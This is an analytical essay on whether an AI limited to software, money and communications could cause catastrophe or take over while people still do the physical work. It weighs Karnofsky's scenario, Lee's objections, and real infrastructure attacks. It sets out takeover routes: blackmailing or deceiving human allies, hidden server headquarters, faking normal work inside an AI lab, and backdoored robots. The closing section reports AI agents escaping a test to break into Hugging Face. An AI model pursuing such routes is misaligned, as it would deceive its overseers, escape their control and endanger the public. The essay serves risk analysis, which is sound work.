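# Could AI Cause a Catastrophe While Humans Still Do the Physical Work?

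## What the question asks and what counts as catastrophe

In many arguments about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), the system controls robots, mines and factories. In others, it only runs software, handles money, writes messages and makes plans, while people still do the physical work. Critics of the second kind of argument reply that an AI without robots cannot build weapons, hold territory or keep its power plants running, so it depends on people who could stop helping. The amount of protection this dependence offers varies with the definition of catastrophe.

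If a server fails at a company that has handed its bank accounts, email and purchasing to an AI system, the system can detect the fault, shift work to other machines, order and pay for a spare part, and book a technician, but it cannot pull out the dead server. *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (iPhone in Canada, 2026) describes the usual routine, in which a technician walks down long rows of racks and unplugs cables, presses power buttons or replaces faulty parts by hand.

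A critic thinks that technician has a veto, since the machines will fail one by one if the staff stay at home. Someone who takes the modest arguments seriously sees an ordinary work order, which the technician is paid to carry out, may not know was issued by software, and has no particular reason to refuse. Both descriptions are accurate. The two sides disagree about whether enough people would refuse in time.

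The data centre example may also become outdated. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). tbreak reports that, for now, the robots are slower than technicians, struggle with cables on the floor and need people to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. One worker guessed that a robot good at swapping cables could replace up to 80 percent of some workloads. Outside the data centre, power grids and water systems also depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and field technicians, according to Fortune (2026).

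A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. An AI agent is one that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, running code or spending money. Digital-only delegation means giving AI control of software, accounts, communications and planning while people do the physical work, as the company in the example does. Physical automation means that machines do the mining, manufacturing, construction, transport and repair with little or no human labour. A human intermediary is a person who carries out a physical or legal act for an AI, knowingly or not, such as the technician or a director who signs a contract that an AI drafted.

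### The borderline case of industrial control systems

The line between digital and physical work is less clear than the server example suggests. An industrial control system consists of software and electronics that operate physical equipment such as circuit breakers, pumps and valves. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how these systems work in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as the water level in a tank, and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor, then makes the change. This loop may repeat every few milliseconds or every few minutes, and some processes must be controlled faster and more regularly than people can reliably manage. According to NIST, this kind of technology is used in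 all sixteen sectors that the US government lists as critical infrastructure.

An AI that gained command of such a system could therefore open a valve without a robot. The effects could also spread to other systems. NIST describes a hypothetical case in which the microwave network that carries a power grid's control signals develops a fault, and operators can no longer monitor or control the grid. A large generating unit drops offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts that affect refineries, water treatment plants and pipelines.

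People still install and repair all of this equipment, and they can often run it by hand. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), published by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, illustrates this division of work with an AI system that predicts an industrial generator's failure 30 days ahead and maintenance staff who do the repair. The agencies place predictive models close to the machinery and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mainly in business offices. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to keep the ability to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need in an outage. Because the document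 is guidance, it is better evidence of what the agencies fear than of what plant operators do.

### Three outcomes under one word

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, sets a low bar for catastrophe. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The bill, as worded in a committee analysis for the California Assembly, requires only that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, so a human could do the physical part.

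Philosophers tend to use "catastrophe" for something far larger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with human-level ability across most intellectual work), uses "AGI takeover catastrophe" to cover humanity's loss of control over its future, disenfranchisement so severe that nobody can lead a flourishing life, and extinction. Public estimates of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings about some such disaster, also cover different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Elon Musk puts the probability at around 20 percent, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, but they may not be estimating the same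 event.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a conceptual study of how AI could contribute to permanent disaster, provides a more careful classification. With small changes, that classification gives the three outcomes that matter most for the question of physical work.

Mass harm means very large loss of life or damage that humanity can recover from. The study's closest category is "recoverable disruption or catastrophe".

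Permanent disempowerment means that humans survive but lose, for good, the ability to steer what happens to them. Sienicki and Sienicki require that humanity lose both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term direction and every realistic means of regaining it. People could remain numerous, healthy and rich.

Extinction is the death of every human being. A disaster that killed billions would fall short of it if anyone survived.

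Sienicki and Sienicki include one more endpoint, irreversible civilizational collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild. It is worse than mass harm, which by definition allows recovery. Anyone arguing for it faces a burden much like that of arguing for extinction, because they have to explain why scattered survivors would never regain what they had lost. Takeover, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, is a way of reaching an outcome and may or may not involve killing people.

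### Why evidence for one outcome does not establish another

If an AI caused a blackout across a continent, that would be strong evidence about mass harm but weak evidence about extinction. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, and some could adapt after modern institutions had failed. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction to supply an additional mechanism that would eliminate the survivors. Their outline of the route to extinction through disaster has several steps, each of which needs its own evidence: a hazardous process produces real-world effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, a civilization-scale catastrophe follows, and then preservation or recovery fails.

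People can become disempowered without a disaster if they and their institutions hand important decisions to AI, become less able to influence events themselves, and lose the means to reverse the transfer. Evidence about weapons or blackouts has little bearing on this process. Delegation alone does not prove disempowerment either, because people who delegate may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

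Sienicki and Sienicki also write the separation as a piece of probability accounting. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let E be the event that humanity reaches at least one of the permanent endpoints, and let Q be the probability of avoiding all of them if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose P(C) is 10 percent and Q, the chance that survivors keep or recover what matters, is 95 percent. The first term is then 0.5 percent. A successful attack on a power grid might persuade an observer to double P(C), which would raise the term to 1 percent, but the attack would be little evidence about Q. The last term covers permanent losses that happen without the catastrophe, such as slow disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates. The equation is true whatever the numbers are, and it shows which number a given piece of evidence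 should change.

Permanence is especially hard to establish, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover after eighty. Anyone who argues that disempowerment would be permanent has to explain what would prevent people from ever regaining control.

A forecaster can also consistently expect one of these outcomes soon and another much later. In a post that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, David Dalrymple put human extinction 10 to 20 years away and an irrecoverable loss of control only 1 to 5 years away. He expected the loss of control to come through economic competition or "psychological parasitism", neither of which obviously requires a robot. He doesn't explain in the quoted passage how he arrived at the dates.

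### The objection that AI has no body

Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection by arguing that a body is one of several channels of influence, and that an AI can also act through software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They cite two research systems from 2023, ReAct and Toolformer. ReAct alternates between generating reasoning and taking actions, and uses the result of each action to choose the next. Toolformer learned to call outside programs such as calculators and search tools. Sienicki and Sienicki add that neither result shows unrestricted autonomy or an ability to run critical infrastructure reliably.

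This answers the claim that software cannot affect the physical world, though the control loops in any waterworks would have been enough to refute it. A critic can accept all of this and still ask how much an AI could do through channels that belong to other people, since an operator can disconnect an interface or refuse an instruction.

Whether that refusal is a real safeguard depends on the operator's situation. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people who approve an AI's actions need adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to stop them, and that routine approval without scrutiny provides little protection. The technician with the work order is competent and could certainly refuse the job, but probably has no sign that this repair differs from last week's.

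### Three jobs that take physical work

The question "Does digital control suffice?" leaves open what digital control must suffice for. A catastrophe could require up to three distinct physical tasks.

One kind of physical work is doing the damage, which means making something break, burn, spread or stop. A control system can sometimes do this on command, and people acting on an AI's instructions or advice can do much more. The AI may not have to stay active, since a single action in a fragile network could start failures that continue by themselves.

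Another is holding power against resistance. People who notice what is happening can cut cables, restore backups, arrest accomplices or send soldiers to a data centre. An AI without machines of its own would have to get other people to stop them, or lead them to choose not to act. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki describe how an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to shut a system down, yet hesitate because essential services run on it and no workable substitute exists. Independent fallback systems and staff who still know the old procedures would make a shutdown less disruptive.

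The last is keeping the AI running afterwards, which takes electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips. People can supply these while they are alive and working, but if they are dead, AI systems and machinery would have to maintain and copy themselves without any humans, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. The ability to operate without human maintainers is also one of the four requirements in a RAND study of extinction risk.

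Crossing the jobs with the outcomes gives nine questions.

| | Doing the damage | Holding power against resistance | Keeping the AI running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Can software, or people acting on its output, kill or injure very large numbers? | Can the harm finish before anyone intervenes? | Can the AI stay online long enough to do the harm? |
| Permanent disempowerment | Does this outcome require any damage at all? | What would stop people from taking control back, indefinitely? | Would human workers keep maintaining the system, and could they refuse? |
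| Extinction | What would reach the last scattered survivors? | Could people who know they are under attack stop it? | Who repairs the machines once the workforce is dying? |

The last question in the extinction row is easy to underrate. An AI whose only goal was to end humanity would not need to outlast it. But unless the deaths came almost all at once, the crews who maintain the grid and the data centres would be gone partway through, and the AI would have to pursue any survivors using hardware that nobody was repairing. Disempowerment avoids this problem because the workforce stays alive and can continue maintenance, but those millions of workers might stop working at some point while it lasts.

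## Karnofsky's argument for AI without bodies, and Lee's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that AI systems without bodies could defeat all of humanity. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he asks readers to suppose that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity, and considers whether the attempt could succeed. He does not try to show that AI systems would have this aim. By defeat he means that the systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, so his argument is about extinction and permanent disempowerment.

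Karnofsky thinks AIs could be dangerous even if each could do only roughly what a person can do while working remotely from a computer, because there would be so many of them. His argument doesn't require the kind of AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had described earlier, which was far cleverer than any person and could redesign itself, manipulate people and invent weapons that no army could match.

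### How many copies could run at once

Developers spend an enormous amount of computing power once, to train a model, and much less each time they run it. Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power advanced AI might need. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10^30 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first by the second gives:

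10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

The estimate is a ratio, so a tenfold error in either assumption changes it tenfold. Karnofsky chose values that fit an early arrival, around 2036, and says that Cotra's central estimates would give more copies at a later date. He also treats 300 million copies as a starting point, since they could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

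However, all these workers would be remote, so although 300 million of them could design a factory in an afternoon, they would still need someone to build it.

### Money, allies and a headquarters

Karnofsky expects AI systems to make money first. Copies of them with the skills of well-paid engineers, scientists and traders could earn a great deal, and they could spend it without meeting anyone, since a customer can rent servers, sign a contract and wire funds online.

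Karnofsky suggests the AI systems could then recruit people through manipulation, deception, blackmail or honest promises, such as better treatment for helpers once the AI systems are in charge. These allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Threats might also win the help of a few political leaders or heads of AI companies, who have much more to offer.

The property matters because, if everyone could see what the AI systems were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. In Karnofsky's scenario, the systems therefore acquire an "AI headquarters", where they can run servers, do research and eventually build military equipment. It would officially belong to a human, so the authorities might not notice it. Alternatively, AI copies inside an AI company could fake signs of normal work while using the company's own servers as their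 base. Karnofsky thinks a headquarters could eventually become dangerous enough, and its purpose remain unclear enough, that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

He considers two starting points. In the first, which he expects, businesses use AI systems throughout the economy, and the systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow. He compares them to a population that avoids hopeless local revolts and waits for a chance to rise together. In the second, people deliberately run very few human-level systems. That leaves a lot of computing power for an escaped AI to hack or rent, a situation that the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

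Karnofsky draws on the same steps to explain how AI systems could be dangerous without bodies. They could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money. He compares them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about those humans, and so we should worry about AI systems in the same position.

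The comparison is useful because it sets aside whether machines can really think and asks what capable people could do from a distance. But the people in it have their own planet, where nobody on Earth could cut off their electricity or search their buildings, while every copy of an AI runs on a server in a building that people can enter. The comparison therefore gives the attackers a secure base from the start, which is what Karnofsky most needs to show AI systems could get. He concedes that the threat of being unplugged would make their task harder, and calls his account of how they might avoid it "necessarily speculative".

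By the final conflict in Karnofsky's scenario, the AI attackers have their own factories, robots and drones, or control other people's. Delegating only digital work to AIs gets them to the point where they can start building, and human workers would have to do much of that building. Karnofsky and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers technology, disagree mainly about whether those workers would go along with it.

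### Lee's physicalism

In 2023 Lee published *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* in his newsletter, Understanding AI. He finds it plausible that AI will match or exceed human thinking, and that millions of virtual programmers will speed up its improvement. But he argues that intelligence alone would not give AI control, because nobody can control the world without manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and a rogue AI would start with none of them. He calls the view he opposes "singularism" and his own "physicalism", which holds that the better defence is to keep humans firmly in control of the physical world.

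His main example is the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a new kind of bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt and got Albert Einstein to sign it, and the US government eventually set up the Manhattan Project to build the bombs. When they were ready, President Truman, not Szilard, decided how to use them.

Lee says the Manhattan Project employed tens of thousands of people, which is too low. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a peak of 125,310 employees in the project's personnel records. Because so many workers quit or lost their jobs, he estimates that a total of about half a million people worked on the bombs used in the war. The correction strengthens Lee's objection, since having the idea was such a small part of the work.

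Lee attributes this to specialisation. A modern weapons expert who travelled back 100,000 years could not dominate a tribe of Neanderthals, because he would starve or be killed before he could make a gun. He would first need metal, which requires mines, furnaces and people who know how to work them. Lee quotes the entrepreneur Anton Troynikov, who says that every tool relies on "another layer of tools below". On this view, human power over nature comes from large societies of specialists and their equipment, and an AI would have to get those people to work for it.

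Lee answered Karnofsky's essay in a comment under his own piece. He supposes that an AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and wants to build an army. In most of the developed world it would need a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Skilled workers would figure out that they were making killer robots, and some would tell the government. Building on a remote island would first require a port and an airport, and deliveries to an uninhabited island would attract attention. Small secret workshops could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would require heavier equipment made in larger plants.

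This is a good argument against a secret robot army, but it works less well against a business that operates openly. Karnofsky also mentions people who unknowingly build robots with hidden back doors, which AI systems could later use to take control. A company that sold ordinary warehouse robots could have a permit, a chief executive who met the mayor, and workers who knew what they were making but didn't know about the back door in the code.

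The bomb is also an unusually demanding example. Lee grants that an AI might trick someone in an existing laboratory into making a dangerous virus, which would take far fewer people. He replies that the AI would still need humans to keep its data centres running. This dependence gives an AI trying to survive a reason not to kill everyone, but it offers less protection against an attack that would harm many people and leave most of the workforce alive.

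### The accomplice problem

Lee thinks an AI would need co-conspirators willing to work on a project for months or years and hide it from their friends and families. He finds it hard to imagine how an AI would win this kind of loyalty from a significant number of people, though it might trick gullible people into sending money or confidential information. People trust old friends more than strangers, trust those who seem similar to themselves, and are easier to persuade in person than by phone or email.

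A plan is harder to keep secret when more people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each accomplice has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, independently of the others. The chance that none of n accomplices exposes it is then 0.99^n, which is about 37 percent for 100 accomplices and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

One percent may be too high an estimate of the leak rate. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated leak rates from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he took the number of people involved and the time until exposure, assumed that the odds of exposure had reached at least 50 percent by then, and worked backwards to a rate. His estimates range from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million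 per person per year. The table shows these rates compounded over five years.

| People who know | Stays secret at 1% each over the whole plan | Stays secret at Grimes's highest rate, five years | Stays secret at Grimes's lowest rate, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 29% | 98% |
| 10,000 | practically never | 0.0005% | 82% |

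Grimes deliberately chose figures that make conspirators seem better at keeping secrets. For PRISM he counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, although far fewer would have known about the programme, and a larger group makes each member look more discreet. Even so, at his lowest leak rate, only 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years before the risk of exposure passed 5 percent. His later correction (2016) to the formula for groups whose size changes does not affect these figures. However, he could only study exposed conspiracies, which may have made secrets look harder to keep.

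An AI's accomplices would probably leak more than the staff of an intelligence agency, who have a lawful employer and a career to protect, and who face prosecution if they talk. But an AI could deal with each recruit separately, so a confession would reveal little more than one rented building. Grimes's assumption that a single leak ruins the whole plan would then no longer hold.

A leak also matters only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it. The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people and about 100 of suspected espionage, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). The Soviet Union learned nearly everything about the bomb, as Wellerstein notes in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy* (2013). These leaks didn't stop the project, because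 the government investigating them was also building the bomb. By contrast, leaks about an AI's plan would reach governments with strong reason to stop it.

The same official history attributes the secrecy that did hold largely to patriotism and "loyalty to the fighting men". An AI could not draw on those feelings unless its recruits thought they were serving their country.

### Which plans need people who know

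The calculation covers only people who know the secret, and most of a large workforce may not know it. Half a million people helped to make the bomb in the Manhattan Project. Many of them learned what they had been working on when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Supervisors told workers only what they needed to know, and the project forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone else, as the Nuclear Museum describes.

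The early steps in Karnofsky's argument require almost no one who knows they are working for an AI. A bank, a landlord and a cloud provider can deal with a customer they never meet. One reader of Lee's essay pointed out that he could use money from remote jobs to hire people in cities he would never visit. The director of a front company might believe that he worked for a private investor. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay on how AI could act without a body, divides possible helpers into people who don't know they work for an AI, people who think the AI is on their side, victims of blackmail, and people who want to do harm. Those in the first group can't reveal a conspiracy they don't know about, but they can still notice something odd and report it.

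But keeping workers unaware of the purpose of their work depends on a cover story. The Manhattan Project could use the world war to explain its secrecy, and White House backing kept it funded. A private weapons plant would have neither, so the permits and curious officials Lee points to are a serious obstacle.

The cover story also stops working once the conflict is in the open. An electrician who had spent years maintaining an anonymous server building would find out whose it was. He and everyone else who kept it running would then have to become knowing accomplices or leave. This matters little for a plan that does its damage quickly, because their work is already finished. But a plan to hold power for decades would have to survive losing its unwitting workers, so Lee's objection is much stronger against permanent disempowerment by force than against mass harm.

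### The dictator comparison

Human rulers also depend on other people to do physical work for them. *Memetic Judo #2* credits Karl von Wendt with the point that if an AI could not significantly change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who cannot invade another country on his own. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because it leaves out how dictators get others to act for them.

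The political philosopher Hannah Arendt described this dependence in *Reflections on Violence* (1969), long before the debate about AI. She argued that no government has ever rested on violence alone, and that even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and a network of informers. A government's superiority in weapons lasts only while soldiers and police obey. When they stop, the weapons can change hands, as happened within a few hours in some cases during the Hungarian Revolution. She wrote that slaves always outnumbered their masters, who kept control because they were organised and stood by one another.

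A dictator usually inherits an army, a police force and a treasury, and has officers whose careers depend on his. Many of his supporters know him and each other personally. An AI that recruited strangers online would have followers who were scattered, shared no history and had no reason to protect one another.

An AI would do better to gain influence over an institution that already works. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might do this by threatening political leaders or company heads, whose staff would keep taking their orders. Some of Arendt's history supports him. She notes that powerless regimes have survived for long periods because nobody tested them, so people may keep obeying an institution well after it has lost its real strength. An AI that ruled through a ministry would benefit from that habit, at least until the staff found out.

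Arendt allowed one exception to the rule that rulers need supporters. She wrote that robot soldiers would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might let one man with a pushbutton destroy whomever he pleased.

### Keeping people in charge of physical assets

Lee's policy proposal would keep AI from acquiring that kind of independence. He wants the computers that run safety-critical equipment, such as power plants and pipelines, to be on physically separate networks controlled by workers on site, and he wants militaries to keep humans in control of drones and other weapons. For self-driving cars, he suggests a manual override or, if nobody can secure them against hacking, perhaps a limit on their number. He also urges careful thought before society deploys large numbers of capable robots. Lee argues that most of these measures are worth taking anyway to guard against terrorists and hostile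 governments, and he cites past attacks on industrial systems as evidence that the threat is real but manageable.

The proposal is attractive because it does not require anyone to verify that an AI's goals are good, which is hard to do, and because a separate network also protects a pipeline from human hackers. But it would be difficult to carry out. One reader objected that limits on robots would give up large productivity gains, which would go to the companies and countries that ignored the limits. Readers also disagreed about what a rule could cover. One proposed that only an on-site operator be allowed to control a repair robot. Another answered that inspectors could see whether a robot had human-level dexterity but could not easily tell whether it had a wireless connection.

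Like the technician with the work order, the workers on site may also see no sign that anything is wrong. Another reader cited an Amazon warehouse, where people take items off shelves and pack them as the software directs. A rogue AI that took over the software could ship anything without the workers noticing, so it would need no loyal accomplices. Lee called the example interesting but could not see how anyone would get from traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones to control of the world. He has a point about world control, but the warehouse workers would not be much of a safeguard.

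### What the AI of late 2026 changes

Karnofsky's premise about ability has become more plausible since 2022, because AI agents now do a good deal of the software work that an employee could do from a laptop. His premise about money is also more plausible, because a system that can do remote work can earn money from it.

The number of copies is also no longer purely hypothetical. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's models produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write). If a person thinks through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, that output matches the daily thinking of 80 million people. A comparison based on the tokens GPT-5 needed to complete software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the methods to estimate 7 million digital workers,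 with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The median is about one fortieth of Karnofsky's figure, and it covers only tasks that AI could already do. The amount of hardware has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI has the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard AI chip, compared with 1.1 million in the earlier estimate. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million AI copies at 50 times human thinking speed, equivalent to the thinking of 50 million people. Karnofsky's number looks high for the present but plausible for the next few years.

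The premise about a secure base has gained less support. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a prototype computer virus that uses AI models to spread and runs them on the machines it infects. This makes it more plausible that an AI could find places to run without permission. But Karnofsky's argument requires a headquarters that survives after people find it, and the owner of an infected computer can still switch it off.

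Better software has done little to strengthen the rest of the argument. Experiments show that AI can persuade people in conversation, but not that it could keep them secretly loyal for years. Permits, ports and heavy industry are as slow as they were when Lee wrote. He has, however, made a concession about specialised labour. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry out its instructions. Lee agreed that this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, if enough people were willing. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, and he did not think they would put up with it.

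## What attacks through software have done to power, fuel and money

Lee regards cyberattacks on infrastructure as a manageable nuisance. Past attacks are a fair test of his view because most of the attackers, like an AI without robots, could send commands to equipment but had nobody on site to guard it or stop other people from fixing it.

### The blackout in Ukraine

On the afternoon of December 23, 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers, according to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. Each customer is a household or business, so the number of people who lost power was higher. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

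Utility workers ended the blackout by going to the substations, switching them from automatic to manual mode and closing the breakers by hand, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation that analysed the attack. All customers had power again within three to six hours. At one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, the attack disconnected 30 substations and cut power to 80,000 customers at around 3:30 p.m. The company had reconnected everyone by 6:56 p.m.

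The attackers had tried to slow this work. They wiped control computers, ruined devices that carried commands to the substations and, in one case, placed thousands of calls to a company's call centre so that customers could not report outages. The crews could close a breaker without any of these systems. But because of the damage, the companies were still running under constraints two months later, when CISA published its account.

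*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's centre for sharing information about threats, rates the effect on the power system as low. Only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers lost power, and not for long. The attackers spent far longer preparing than the outage lasted. The report traces the first intrusions to spring 2015 and says the attackers could have spent six months or more inside the power companies' networks.

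SANS notes that utilities have lost their grid control computers for long periods without an outage, because power keeps flowing until something changes the state of the equipment. To cut the power, the attackers therefore had to operate the breakers, and a worker at the substation could reverse what they had done.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a malicious program that became public in 2010, probably did damage that nobody could undo by flipping a switch. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used inspectors' reports to study an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in fast-spinning machines called centrifuges. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of them, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Stuxnet could change the speed of such machines while hiding its presence from the operators.

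Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the breakages but could not prove it. Up to 10 percent of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway, and they could not confirm that the plant used the exact equipment that Stuxnet targeted.

The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, so the program would have had to arrive on a removable drive. Employees may have carried it in without knowing, which would make them human intermediaries. Natanz had roughly the separate network that Lee recommends for power plants and pipelines. Such a network is harder to attack, but its security depends on what staff bring into the building.

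Iran recovered by replacing broken centrifuges, and had designed the plant so that staff could do this quickly. Its output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges were breaking, although it stayed well below what the machines should have produced. The worst-hit part of the plant took longer to recover, and some of its centrifuges were still out of use in August 2010. The same institute concluded in a later report, quoted by Iran Times, that the attack had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 but had not stopped the build-up of enriched uranium.

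### Colonial Pipeline

Just before 5 a.m. on May 7, 2021, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note on the company's office network. A criminal group had locked the company's computers. By 6:10 a.m., staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of its pipeline, which carries about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, gave this timeline in testimony printed in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

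When Blount testified a month later, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the systems that run the pipeline. Staff had shut the pipeline down as a precaution, and Blount said that even a 1 percent chance of an intrusion there would have justified the shutdown. The five-day stoppage caused shortages and higher prices, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021), and one school district in North Carolina canceled in-person classes for a day. A senator at the hearing said nearly 16,000 filling stations had run out of fuel. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in the queues.

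Much of this harm came from how people responded. An attacker may not need to reach the machinery if its operators can no longer be sure it is safe to run.

Colonial had less success with manual operation than the Ukrainian companies did. Workers read pressure gauges in the field and ran small sections of the pipeline by hand, but the operations team decided that repairing the computers would be quicker than running the whole pipeline manually. Blount told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that many of the people who once ran the pipeline by hand had retired and the company had relied on the last of that generation.

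| | Physical damage | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Communication devices at substations | 3 to 6 hours without power; constrained operation for at least two months | Crews closed breakers by hand |
| Stuxnet, around 2009–10 | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Months in the worst-hit part of the plant | Iran replaced broken machines and shut others down to limit the damage |
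| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None found | 5 days without normal service | Staff restored the computers and ran small sections by hand |

### Repair time and waiting time

The harm from an outage depends on how long it takes to restore service, by repairing it or running it manually, and how long others can manage without it. Restoring power in Ukraine took a few hours, and most households can get through an evening without electricity. Colonial needed five days, longer than many filling stations' stocks lasted once drivers began panic-buying. Blount said his main concern on the first day was fuel for ambulances and other emergency services.

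Suppose a hospital has enough generator fuel for three days. A six-hour blackout would use a twelfth of it, but a ten-day blackout would leave the hospital without power for a week unless someone delivered more. The delivery company needs working pumps and telephones, which may also have failed. Repair crews need fuel and telephones too, so a large enough outage slows repairs.

To kill on a large scale, an outage would therefore have to cover a wide area and last a long time. After a small outage, neighbouring regions can send crews, fuel and spare parts. E-ISAC and SANS encourage utilities to plan for this help in advance. If a whole continent lost power at once, no neighbouring region could help. Destroyed equipment is worse than an open breaker because repairs depend on spares and on factories that may have no electricity themselves. Extreme cold or heat also shortens the time people can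 go without power.

A winter storm in Texas gives some idea of how deadly a larger power cut could be. In February 2021 it cut off power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, some of them for days. That was about 20 times as many customers as lost power in Ukraine, and they lost it for much longer and in freezing weather. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them from exposure to cold. If an AI caused a disaster this deadly, it would easily pass the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's law, but a million deaths would be thousands of times as many.

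### How long manual recovery will remain a safeguard

Crews who know how to close a breaker by hand keep that knowledge after a cyberattack, but companies can lose it over time. Retirements can cause this loss, as they did at Colonial, and cybersecurity agencies worry that plant staff who come to rely on AI could lose their skills too. SANS warns that utilities more reliant on automation than Ukraine's may not be able to restore large parts of their systems by hand.

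AI may also let one attacker hit more places at once. E-ISAC and SANS thought the Ukraine attackers' greatest strength was their ability to study three companies' networks over a long period and then strike them together, rather than any particular tool. Many copies of an AI could do this patient, skilled computer work in parallel.

Recovering from a hundred attacks like the one in Ukraine might not be a hundred times harder than recovering from one, because each company has its own crews. If the companies all had working manual controls, they might restore power by the evening. An attacker who remained in the networks could try to open the breakers again, but switching a substation to manual mode normally cuts off remote commands. Recovery would be much harder if the attacks destroyed equipment, because the companies would then compete for the same spares and outside engineers.

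### The AI break-ins of 2026

People planned and carried out the attacks on Ukraine, Natanz and Colonial. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) calls this "the first significant autonomous AI hack."

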